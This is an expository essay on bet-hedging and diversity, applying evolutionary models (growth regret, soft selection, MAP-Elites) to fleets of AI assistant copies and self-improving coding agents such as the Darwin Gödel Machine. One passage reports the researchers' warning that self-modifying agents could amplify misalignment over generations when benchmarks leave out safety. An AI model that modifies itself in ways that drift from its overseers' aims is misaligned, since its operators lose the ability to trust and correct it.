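Variation alone is weak evidence of hedging because it also arises by accident. Genetically identical cells, for example, differ partly because each contains only a few copies of some molecules. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, a study of how strongly individual fruit flies prefer light, applies the biologist Andrew Simons's six grades of evidence for bet-hedging. The lowest is a description of a trait that might be a hedge. The two highest are an experiment showing that the variation raises geometric-mean success in a changing environment, and a match between the amount of variation and the predicted optimum. The fly study claims only the lowest three.

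### The Brennan–Lo model

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the theory to copies of an AI agent, using a model that Brennan and Lo developed in 2011. Suppose someone asks an assistant to share a document. It can send the document and complete its task, or withhold it and follow a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations people reward sending, and in the other 20 per cent they reward withholding. The copies cannot tell beforehand which action people will reward, but it is the same for every copy in a generation. Each copy that takes the rewarded action leaves *m* copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

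Reproduction here means any procedure that keeps or drops copies based on what they did. For example, a training loop may keep the copies that scored well, or a platform may cut off a copy that broke a rule.

A copy that always sends the document succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and no other rule gives a copy a better chance. But if every copy follows this rule, the lineage ends in the first generation where success requires withholding the document. The lineage's chance of surviving ten generations is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰).

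Now suppose that a share *f* of the copies sends and the rest withhold. The lineage multiplies by *mf* when people reward sending and by *m*(1 − *f*) when they reward withholding, so its expected log growth per generation is

*G*(*f*) = 0.8 ln(*mf*) + 0.2 ln(*m*(1 − *f*)).

The slope is zero at the maximum, so 0.8/*f* = 0.2/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage therefore divides its copies 80 to 20, matching how often each action pays off. Each copy in it succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In the table, each success leaves two copies, and the last column shows the result if every copy faced an independent risk.

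| Share that sends | A copy's chance of success | Log growth, shared risk | Growth lost, shared risk | Log growth, independent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.193 | 0 | 0.307 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.053 | 0.140 | 0.432 |
| 1 | 80% | −∞ | Infinite | 0.470 |

Small differences in log growth compound into very large differences in the number of descendants. If 80 of the next 100 generations reward sending, one copy will have about 235 million descendants under an 80 to 20 division, about 200 under a 95 to 5 division, and exactly one under an even division.

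### Growth regret

Brennan and colleagues call the growth that a lineage loses by departing from the best division its growth regret. If *p* is the share of generations that reward sending, the best division has *f* = *p*. Subtracting *G*(*f*) from *G*(*p*) cancels *m* and leaves

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *f* from *p*, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is the average of ln(true probability/assumed probability) over all outcomes, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero only when the two sets are identical. For *f* = 0.95 it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05), or 0.140, as in the table. The same expression gives the growth a gambler loses by dividing a stake according to the wrong probabilities.

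Close to the optimum, the loss is approximately

(*f* − *p*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)),

as Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, also show. Doubling a small error therefore roughly quadruples the loss. The approximation hides a difference between the two directions, however. Sending too rarely by ten points (*f* = 0.7) loses 0.026 per generation, while sending too often by ten points (*f* = 0.9) loses 0.044, because it leaves too few copies to survive when withholding pays off.

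Even with the best division, 80 to 20, the lineage grows only if *m* is above about 1.65. If each success left 1.6 copies, the lineage would shrink by about 3 per cent per generation in the long run, and it would shrink faster with any other division.

### When the copies don't share the risk

If each copy serves a different user and the users judge independently, about the same share of copies succeeds in every generation. The lineage then grows by the steady factor

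*m*(0.8*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)).

This is highest at *f* = 1, where it equals 1.6 for *m* = 2, compared with a factor of 1.36 for an 80 to 20 division. The large number of copies has already spread the risk, so any copy that withholds lowers the average.

Brennan and colleagues also consider cases between these extremes. If people reward the same action for all copies in half the generations and judge each copy separately in the rest, the best share to send is about 0.88. If they reward the same action for all copies in only one generation in ten, the best share is about 0.97.

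A model of birds that nest in reeds shows how widespread a risk may have to be before a hedge pays. In Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, a nest higher up loses more chicks to predators, while a flood destroys every nest below the water. Suppose ground nests have a success of 1 without a flood and 0 in one, and nests just above flood level have 0.6 either way. If a flood comes with probability *p* and reaches a share *s* of the nests, Haaland and Botero's formula gives ground-nesters a long-term success of

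(1 − *s*)^*p*.

If floods come one year in four, this falls below 0.6 only when they reach more than 87 per cent of the nests. In the simulations, birds evolved to nest on the ground when floods were local or when each bird could nest several times. They evolved to nest higher up when floods were widespread and frequent and each bird had few chances to nest.

Each response left the birds exposed to a different change in flooding. Ground-nesters were vulnerable when floods became more frequent or more widespread. High-nesters coped with those changes, but a flood higher than any before could drown them all. Hedging against disasters of one size may therefore give no protection against larger ones.

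### What the 80 to 20 result assumes

The exact match between the two frequencies depends on three assumptions. All copies face the same state, a copy that takes the wrong action leaves no descendants, and the lineage is large enough that exactly the intended share takes each action.

The match depends on the assumption that a wrong decision leaves no copies. Brennan and colleagues find that if wrongly sending a document instead leaves a tenth as many copies as a correct send would, the best share to send rises from 0.8 to 0.889, and matching lowers log growth by 0.017 per generation compared with that best share. If a wrong send leaves a fifth or more, always sending is best in this model, even though all the risk is still shared.

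In a small lineage, the share of copies taking each action can differ by chance from the intended share. If five copies each send independently with probability 0.8, all five send 33 per cent of the time, and the lineage has no protection in that generation. With 100 copies this almost never happens. A developer can avoid the problem by assigning each copy its action, for instance by serial number.

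The connection with real systems is also untested. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks to examine related questions about learning, but they say it is still an open question whether language models match probabilities in this way.

### From growing lineages to deployed copies

Unlike a lineage in the model, the thousand machinery assistants can be replaced if they all fail on the same night, because the developer still has the weights. Suppose the safe action at every site is to stop the machine in 80 per cent of years and to leave it running in the other 20 per cent, with no warning of which kind of year is coming. If every copy always stops, an average of 200 sites are harmed each year (0.2 × 1,000). If 800 copies stop and 200 do not, the average is 320 (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 800).

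So the division that makes a lineage grow fastest raises expected harm by 60 per cent here, though it prevents all thousand sites from failing together. If the aim is to keep the number of failures below 900, the developer needs only 101 copies that leave the machine running, and expected harm is then about 261. If harm to 800 sites is already a catastrophe, the chance of one is 20 per cent under both the 80 to 20 division and the uniform deployment. The right size of hedge depends on the harm function, whereas in the growth model it depends only on how often each action succeeds.

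The growth result fits better when losses compound. If a group of trading agents reinvests its earnings, losing most of its money this year leaves it less to invest next year, and it can never recover from losing everything. If all the agents make the same bet, their fund faces the same risk as the lineage whose copies always send.

Irreversible harm is a reason for caution, but the 80 to 20 division does not protect against it. Suppose a wrong action closes a site for good and a right action merely keeps it open, so that *m* is 1. Over a decade with eight ordinary years and two adverse ones, the 80 to 20 division would leave about 7 of the thousand sites open. If every copy always stopped the machine, there would be an 11 per cent chance that all thousand sites stayed open for ten years, and otherwise none would. Neither policy is acceptable. A developer needs a less damaging action, such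 as calling a person, more than the right mixture of two damaging ones. Brennan and colleagues list the lack of such options, including asking for clarification, among the limits of their model.

The lineage that grows in the model is also not what people want to protect. With an 80 to 20 split, the assistant sends a document it should have withheld in 16 per cent of all choices, and withholds one it should have sent in another 16 per cent. The lineage prospers because survivors replace the copies that were wrong, but replacing them does not undo the leaks.

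### A coin instead of a second model

Even where a division is worth having, a single randomising policy can produce it, as in Brennan and colleagues' model. This is much cheaper than training and testing several models, and a developer can change the shares by changing one number.

The coin protects only against uncertainty about which of the known actions is right. It does not protect against a flaw in the shared weights, which a second model might not have. The bet-hedging result is therefore a weak argument for buying several models, because it doesn't estimate how likely they are to share hidden flaws.

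Information about the coming state is worth more than either arrangement. In the example with two copies per success, the best division has a log growth of 0.193. If every copy could predict from a cue which action would succeed, all of them could take it every time, and log growth would be ln 2, or 0.693. The copies would act alike within each generation and lose nothing to the shared risk. This depends on the cue remaining reliable, and day length did not remain reliable for the snowshoe hares.

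### When one violation is fatal

Splitting copies between two actions is dangerous if one of the actions can end the whole deployment. For example, a regulator might halt the assistant after a single serious breach, shutting down even the copies that behaved well. If each of a thousand copies had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of committing such a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 63 per cent.

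Brennan and colleagues compare learning with a hard prohibition in this setting. They consider requests that the assistant should always refuse, and an agent that learns this from experience. The agent starts out undecided, and after *n* such requests it still complies with probability 1/(*n* + 2). Over 139 requests it breaks the rule 4.5 times on average, and its chance of never doing so is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 139/140 = 1/140, or 0.7 per cent.

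The developer can instead start the agent off as if it had already seen people reward refusal 10,000 times. The expected number of violations then falls to 0.014. A single copy has a 98.6 per cent chance of getting through all 139 requests without a violation, but the chance that a hundred copies all do so is only 25 per cent. Over an unlimited run, every agent that learns in this way will eventually break the rule. A hard prohibition prevents this by making the action unavailable whatever the agent has experienced.

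But a prohibition can be mistaken. Suppose the assistant should comply with 5 per cent of these requests, and that copies which wrongly refuse leave no successors. A lineage with the prohibition then ends after 20 such requests on average. The strongly cautious learner is hardly safer, because its copies comply so rarely that often none survives a request they should have granted. A deployment of 100 such copies survives 139 requests only about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for copies that started undecided. So if a violation ends the deployment and the developer isn't sure of the rule, none of these designs guarantees survival.

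This result depends heavily on the penalty for wrongly refusing. Suppose copies that wrongly refuse leave half as many successors as they otherwise would, and copies that wrongly comply still leave none. Always refusing then gives the fastest growth as long as compliance is right no more than half the time. An agent could therefore refuse every time while the evidence supported the rule, and start to comply only if it estimated that compliance was right more than half the time.

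For many deployed assistants, this seems closer to the truth than the all-or-nothing version. If a thousand assistants wrongly withhold a document, users can complain and the developer can correct the rule, whereas wrongly leaving a saw running may do harm that no correction can repair. Where refusal is the recoverable mistake, the developer has good reason to make every copy refuse, even though all the copies will be wrong together if the rule is wrong.

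## How natural and artificial populations stay varied

In Brennan and Lo's model, a single inherited rule produces both the copies that send a document and the copies that withhold it, so the variety returns in every generation. A population of different inherited types loses its variety much more easily. If two types of bacterium each start as half of a population and one leaves 5 per cent more offspring per generation, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. After 100 generations the ratio is about 130 to 1, and the type with fewer offspring makes up less than 1 per cent of the population.

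Chance removes types as well, because a type disappears permanently if its last few members happen to leave no offspring. Mérot, Llaurens and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing selection via life-history trade-offs maintains an inversion polymorphism*, therefore treat the long survival of several inherited forms within one species as a puzzle. AI developers lose variety in the same way when they train several versions of a system and copy only the one that scores best.

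### Separate competition in each place

In 1953 Howard Levene showed that two types can coexist if they compete separately in different places. In his model, offspring scatter at random and compete only with others that land in the same place. Each place then supplies a fixed share of the next generation, however well its occupants have done. Biologists call this soft selection. Under hard selection, the survivors from all places mix before they compete for room, so a place with many survivors contributes more than a place with few. Vale (2013), in *Killing them softly*, explains the difference by whether crowding limits numbers before or after the mixing.

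Let *p* be the share of type A among the offspring, *c*₁ and *c*₂ the fixed shares that two places supply, and *A*₁, *A*₂, *B*₁ and *B*₂ the success of types A and B in each place. For organisms with one copy of each gene, A's share in the next generation is

*c*₁ × *pA*₁/(*pA*₁ + (1 − *p*)*B*₁) + *c*₂ × *pA*₂/(*pA*₂ + (1 − *p*)*B*₂).

When A is very rare, the two denominators are almost exactly *B*₁ and *B*₂, so A spreads if

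*c*₁*A*₁/*B*₁ + *c*₂*A*₂/*B*₂ > 1.

Type B spreads when rare if the same inequality holds with the letters exchanged. If both inequalities hold, neither type can drive out the other.

The workshop and hospital specialists, which score 1.0 in their own setting and 0.5 in the other, meet this condition if workshops supply 60 per cent of the next generation. A rare hospital specialist then multiplies by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2, or 1.1, and a rare workshop specialist by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.4. The population settles at 80 per cent workshop specialists and 20 per cent hospital specialists. Under hard selection, only average success matters, and it is 0.8 for the workshop type and 0.7 for the hospital type. Starting from equal numbers, the hospital type falls to 6.5 per cent of the population after 20 generations and keeps falling.

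The mixture that soft selection preserves has an average success of 0.78, lower than the 0.8 of workshop specialists alone. Soft selection also doesn't always preserve variety. A generalist that scores 0.9 in both environments would spread through this mixture and replace both specialists.

A developer who ranks every policy by its average score over a thousand sites is applying hard selection and will discard a policy specialized for hospitals. Keeping the best policy for each kind of site is closer to soft selection.

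Vale applies the distinction to disease. A treatment that limits a pathogen inside each host, before it spreads, should tend to keep the pathogen varied, while one that acts after strains from many hosts have mixed should tend to leave fewer types. Soft selection keeps poorly adapted strains alongside fitter ones. Vale points out that this can help the people fighting the disease, so variety here may be a handicap for the pathogen.

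The mathematical theory of soft and hard selection is much better established than the experimental evidence for it. Vale wrote in 2013 that the theory's most consistent prediction, that hard selection maintains less variety than soft selection, had "yet to be clearly demonstrated". In one of the few tests, Graham Bell grew a mixture of strains of *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga, in a varied environment for 50 generations. Substantial variation remained whichever way he limited their numbers. Vale suggests that 50 generations may have been too few, or that the environment was unsuitable because Bell varied it by mixing nutrients rather than by separating the algae into different places.

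Variety can also persist when a population is spread across different places and few individuals move between them. Promy, Newberry and Gulisija (2023), in *Rapid evolution of phenotypic plasticity in patchy habitats*, simulated two patches that favoured opposite versions of a gene. A second gene, which made the trait more flexible, helped in one patch and did harm in the other. Both versions of this second gene persisted over a wide range of conditions, as long as some individuals migrated but not too many. If the environment then changed suddenly, the population could adapt quickly because it already contained the version it needed. This advantage of variety is a by-product of migration.

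### An advantage to being rare

A type can also persist because it does better when it is rarer. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. The standard illustration is the hawk–dove game, which John Maynard Smith did much to popularize. Two animals compete for a resource worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that costs it *C*, while a dove retreats from a hawk and shares with another dove. Two hawks therefore average (*V* − *C*)/2 each, two doves get *V*/2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove takes all of *V*.

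Let *V* be 4 and *C* be 10, and let *h* be the share of hawks in the population. The average payoffs are

hawk: −3*h* + 4(1 − *h*) = 4 − 7*h*

dove: 0 × *h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 − 2*h*.

Hawks and doves do equally well when *h* is 0.4, which is *V*/*C*. Hawks do better than doves and increase when they are rarer than this, and do worse and decline when they are more common, so the mixture is stable and both types persist.

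The population's average payoff is *V*/2 − *h*²*C*/2, or 2 − 5*h*² with these numbers. At the stable mixture, hawks and doves both average 1.2, which is 40 per cent less than the 2 everyone would get without hawks. But a population without hawks can't last, because the first hawk to appear gets 4 from every dove it meets.

The same mechanism can also be good for the group. If one type of bird eats large seeds and another eats small ones, each does better when rare because fewer birds compete for its food. The mixture also harvests more seeds than either type could alone. So even if we know that two types persist because each has an advantage when rare, we still need to know where that advantage comes from to tell whether the mixture helps the group.

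Establishing that rarity is involved at all can be hard. Mérot and colleagues studied a seaweed fly that carries two forms of a large stretch of chromosome, α and β. In the laboratory, males with two α copies took 12.8 days to mature, compared with 8.8 days for males with two β copies, and larvae with two α copies survived less often. But α males grow larger, and in the model that best fitted the data they had about ten times the mating success of β males. This trade-off between survival and reproduction can keep both forms in the population. Adding an advantage for rare males to the model did not significantly improve the fit.

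The large males succeed partly by dislodging smaller rivals during mating. They then father offspring that the rivals would otherwise have fathered, which does not increase the number of flies.

### A steady supply of mutations

Harmful types can persist simply because mutation keeps producing them. Suppose a fraction *u* of offspring acquire a harmful mutation in each generation, and carriers leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring than others. If carriers make up a small share *q* of the population, mutation adds about *u* to that share each generation and selection removes about *sq*. The two balance when

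*q* = *u*/*s*.

With *u* at 1 in 1,000 and *s* at 10 per cent, about 1 per cent of the population carries the mutation at any time. The average loss of offspring is *s* × *q*, which equals *u*, or 0.1 per cent. If a mutation is more harmful, each carrier loses more offspring but there are fewer carriers, so the average loss stays the same. The same pattern could appear in a supposedly uniform deployment. If each week faulty updates corrupt one copy in a thousand and staff find and repair a tenth of the corrupted copies, about 1 per cent of the copies will behave differently from the rest at any time.

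Mutation can also supply variants that selection then keeps. *Polymorphism and the Red Queen* (Spencer and Walter, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers drew random fitness values for every combination of gene versions and checked whether all the versions would survive. Only 6 in 100,000 sets of values preserved five versions, and none preserved six. Many biologists took this as evidence that selection could not explain the variety they saw in nature. Spencer and Walter instead introduced one new mutation in each generation for 10,000 generations and let selection act on it. Most mutations vanished at once, but a few spread without driving out the others, so variety built up. More built up when the environment deteriorated, because new mutations could more easily outdo existing types whose fitness was falling.

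In these simulations, populations with more versions of the gene generally had lower average fitness. Spencer and Walter acknowledge that this is partly arithmetic, since a population with many versions averages over more fitness values, which cannot all be near the maximum. Still, the result does not support the idea that the most varied populations are the best adapted.

### What survival does not reveal

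When two types coexist in a population for centuries, the variety may be a benefit, a burden or both. It may protect a lineage from bad years, as dormant seeds can. It may also consist of aggressive "hawks" exploiting peaceful "doves", or of harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed.

Removing one type and measuring how the rest do would help to separate these cases. If the biologist removed the hawks, the average payoff would rise from 1.2 to 2, at least until new hawks appeared. Removing the carriers of a harmful mutation or a desert plant's dormant seeds would also raise the average, so the biologist would have to follow the plants through good and bad years to tell whether the seeds were a hedge against bad years or a burden. Such experiments are difficult in nature, but computer scientists can easily run a search with and without the mechanism that keeps it varied.

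### How search algorithms keep variety

An evolutionary algorithm stores a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes altered copies of the better ones. Without safeguards, it tends to fill the population with near-copies of a solution that scored well early on. The search then stalls at a solution that no small change can improve, even if a very different one would be much better. Programmers call this premature convergence, and they have borrowed several remedies from nature.

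Fitness sharing gives rare candidates an advantage. The algorithm divides each candidate's score by its total similarity to the whole population, including itself. Similarity is 1 for identical candidates and falls to zero at a distance the programmer chooses. Suppose a population of 90 can use two designs, one scoring 10 and the other 5, which are so different that their similarity is zero. If all 90 candidates used the better design, each would have a shared score of 10/90, while the first to use the other design would get 5. The shared scores are equal when 60 candidates use the better design and 30 use the other, because 10/60 equals 5/30. The weaker design therefore survives, and a later change may turn it into the stronger one.

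Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, goes further and ignores the score altogether. It rewards a candidate for its average distance from the *k* candidates whose behaviour is most like its own,

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ)/*k*,

where the comparison includes a record of earlier behaviour. Imagine a robot in a maze where the most direct path towards the exit is a dead end. An algorithm that rewards closeness to the exit will fill the dead end with robots, whereas novelty search soon has no reason to send any more there. The drawback is that it may spend most of its effort on behaviour that is new but useless.

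Island methods imitate limited migration. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a search for better document-retrieval programs in which the population is divided into islands that evolve separately. At fixed intervals the top few programs on each island move to neighbouring islands, and each program can move only once. The amount of migration matters, as it did in Promy and colleagues' simulations. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared islands with no links, islands linked in a ring and islands all linked to one another. Some migration was crucial for the best results, but too much reduced variety and worsened the results.

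The closest counterpart to soft selection is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

1. The user chooses a score and a few features in which solutions can differ, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of cells.
2. The algorithm generates some random candidates, scores them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
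3. It picks a stored candidate and makes an altered copy.
4. It scores the copy and finds the cell that matches the copy's features.
5. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the copy moves in. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy. It then returns to step 3.

Suppose three cells hold walking gaits for a robot, sorted by how much they use the left legs. The first cell has a gait that scores 9, the second has one that scores 4, and the third is empty. A new gait that scores 6 and belongs in the second cell replaces the 4. Another that scores 8 but belongs in the first cell is discarded because the gait there scores 9, even though 8 is higher than the 6 that was kept. The sum of the stored scores has risen from 13 to 15. *GAE* (2026) uses this sum, the QD-score (for "quality-diversity"), to measure quality and variety together. The sum can never fall if no score is negative.

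Mouret and Clune reported in a preliminary draft that the best solution MAP-Elites found tended to be better than the best from leading search methods, because MAP-Elites explored more of the possibilities. A mediocre design in one cell can be one small change away from an excellent design in another.

The features the user chooses determine what kind of variety MAP-Elites preserves. *RankEvolve* sorts programs by length and by how much their text differs from other programs. Two programs can differ in both respects and still fail on the same inputs. A developer who wanted policies with different failures would have to build the grid from those failures, for example by sorting policies by which groups of test cases they get wrong.

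### A robot with a store of gaits

Antoine Cully and co-authors gave the best-known demonstration of what such a collection can do in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). They ran MAP-Elites on a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot and stored about 13,000 gaits, which differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground. They then damaged the real robot, for instance by breaking a leg. Its software ran the stored gait with the highest predicted speed, measured the robot's actual speed, and used the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this process until it found a gait that worked well enough, which usually took less than two minutes.

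The gaits were useful because some of them barely relied on the damaged leg. Nobody had to foresee the damage, and the simulation had included only an intact robot. But the robot walked with one gait at a time, and it could make a few poor attempts without serious harm. An assistant that controls a breathing machine could not safely try several responses on a patient to see which one worked.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

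More recent systems use language models to make the changes that random mutation made in older algorithms. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which the user supplies a starting program and an automatic way of scoring programs. The system repeatedly draws a program from its database, along with others as inspiration, and prompts a language model to improve it. It then scores the result and adds promising programs to the database. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known constructions about 75 per cent of the time and improved on them about 20 per cent.

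AlphaEvolve's database draws on MAP-Elites and island methods, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers gave few details. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, gives each island its own grid and sends each new program to its parent's island. AlphaEvolve uses the other programs in its population to help find the best one, which it gives the user at the end of a run.

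The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar idea to an AI agent that rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent built around a language model with fixed weights. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it modify its own tools or way of working. The system then gives the new agent a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but an agent's chances fall as it has more offspring, much as fitness sharing reduces the reward for a common design.

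Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. One version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. A "greedy" version kept the archive but always modified the best agent so far. The table shows the share of tasks solved after 80 rounds on subsets of two coding benchmarks widely used at the time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
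| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive raised the SWE-bench score by 27 percentage points. The greedy version gained nearly 17 of those points because it could return to its best agent after a bad change. The other 10 came from sometimes building on agents that were not the best. On Polyglot, the corresponding gains were 16 and 8 points. So in both tests, about two thirds of the archive's benefit could have come from keeping little more than a copy of the best agent, rather than from variety.

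The remaining third does support keeping inferior variants. On SWE-bench, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, and a search that always built on the highest-scoring agent would have abandoned that line. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 8-point gap is larger than the typical difference between those runs.

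### How much does the variety contribute?

In *Hyperagents*, an overlapping team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method so that agents could also rewrite the procedure they use to make improvements. The team tested it on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Over five runs of each version, the median score for predicting acceptance was 0.710 with an archive and 0.0 without one. For designing rewards, it was 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without one.

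The zero is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent also scored 0.0 on papers. It did not give its answers in the required format, and a run that never fixed the format stayed at zero however well the underlying model could judge papers. The 95 per cent interval without an archive ran from 0.0 to 0.560. An archive seems to have made a run much less likely to get stuck early, as we would expect if it lets the search go back and try another path. The version without an archive always continued from its newest agent, so the comparison again combines the benefit of variety with the benefit of returning to an earlier success.

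Other successors change how the system chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. An agent with a modest score can still count as a good parent if its descendants do well.

Tests on mathematical problems give conflicting results. *CodeEvolve* found that it needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results on its test problems. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that much simpler methods did as well as ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system, when each had a budget of 20 dollars per problem. One method, which asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems. Another, which showed the model a random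 selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so the exact counts could easily change. Their results are also weaker evidence against variety than they may seem, because the two simple methods do not select parents by score. They therefore do not lose variety as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm does, and do not need a mechanism to restore it. The results do cast doubt on whether the elaborate mechanisms justify their complexity. On one problem, changing the method made no difference, but restating the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions improved every method's answer from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better).

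Much of the variety in these searches contributes nothing to the final program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs across four systems, with 100 rounds of search in each run. The line of descent from the starting program to the best final one was typically only four to six steps long. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. A large population of programs can therefore contain far fewer ideas than its size suggests.

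The program with the best score may also be the wrong one to use. Pelleriti and colleagues took four systems' best programs on the public tests of some programming contests and scored them again on private tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, so their apparent improvements did not carry over. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. A developer who has kept several different candidates can test them all on new cases before choosing one.

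### From a varied search to a varied deployment

These experiments mostly measure whether variety helps people find one good program, or helps one robot recover. AlphaEvolve returns its best program, and Zhang and colleagues reported their best agent's scores and did not deploy any of the agents in real work. A developer could accept this evidence, search with thousands of varied policies, and still install the best one at every site.

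A bad variant also does much less harm in a search than in a mixed deployment, where it would be running somebody's machine. Nearly half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench had lost the basic ability to edit code, but they ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so they wasted only time and money.

The agents in a varied archive may still share the same flaws. All the agents in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine descended from one starting agent, relied on the same fixed language models and competed on coding scores. A hidden flaw in a shared model could affect every agent, and selection on coding scores would not act against a flaw that left those scores unchanged. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations.

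An archive can still make a uniform deployment safer if the developer keeps it in reserve, as Cully's robot did with its gaits. Suppose one policy runs all thousand machinery assistants and the developer has ten tested alternatives in storage. If a flaw appears gradually and staff notice it after it has harmed 50 sites, they can switch the other 950 to an alternative without it. If the flaw harms every site on the same night, switching comes too late, whereas a mixed deployment might have spared some.

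## Policies that act together

In the cases so far, one assistant's action has not affected what the others should do. Suppose two assistants guard a workshop with two saws. Both saws give an alarming reading at once, and each assistant has time to stop only one. The best action for either assistant depends on what the other does. If both run the same policy and see the same readings, they will go to the same saw and leave the other one running.

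### One network for the whole team

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Developers often have all the agents use the same network weights, which is called parameter sharing. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) explains that this speeds up learning because the shared policy learns from every agent's experience. If ten agents each play 1,000 practice rounds, a shared network learns from all 10,000, while separate networks learn from only 1,000 each. The team also has to learn common skills, such as steering, only once.

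The drawback of sharing one network is that two agents with the same input will choose their actions in the same way. A simple fix is to include each agent's number in its input, so the network can learn a rule such as "agent 1 takes the left saw and agent 2 takes the right". Developers can also share only some layers of the network and give each agent its own version of the rest.

### When acting differently pays

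Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out when agents that act differently can outperform agents that all act alike. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner rule *T* turns the efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer rule *U* turns the scores into a reward for the team:

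*R* = *U*(*T*(efforts on task 1), …, *T*(efforts on task *M*)).

The heterogeneity gain is the best reward any team can get minus the best reward a team can get when all its agents divide their effort in the same way.

Each of the two saws needs only one attentive assistant, so a saw's score is the larger of the two efforts it receives. One neglected saw can injure somebody, so the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. In Hirshleifer's terms, each saw is a best-shot problem and the workshop is a weakest-link problem. If both assistants give a share *c* of their effort to the left saw and 1 − *c* to the right, the reward is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *c*, which is at most 0.5. If each assistant gives all their effort to a different saw, the reward is 1, which is 0.5 more than the best they can do by splitting their effort identically.

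The gain depends on the two rules and on whether an agent can split its effort across tasks or must choose one. The table gives the results for two agents and two tasks.

| Task score (*T*) | Team reward (*U*) | Gain if agents can split effort | Gain if each must choose one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Lowest score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Largest effort | Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average effort | Lowest score | 0 | 0.5 |
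| Average effort | Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest effort | Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three | Highest score | 0 | 0 |

The general condition depends on the curvature of the rules. A rule is Schur-convex if dividing the same total less evenly never lowers the result, and Schur-concave if doing so never raises it. The sum of the squared efforts is Schur-convex. For example, efforts of 1 and 0 give 1, while two efforts of 0.5 give 0.5. The sum of their square roots is Schur-concave, and there efforts of 1 and 0 give 1, while two efforts of 0.5 give about 1.41.

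If the inner rule is Schur-concave, the gain is zero. Any plan can be changed so that all the agents act alike, by replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team's average effort on that task. This keeps the total effort on each task the same, and spreading it evenly cannot lower the score.

If the inner rule is instead strictly Schur-convex, we can start from the best plan for identical agents and raise the task scores by concentrating the effort on each task in fewer agents. The gain is therefore positive if the reward rises with every task score, unless that plan already puts everyone on a single task, which leaves no effort to concentrate.

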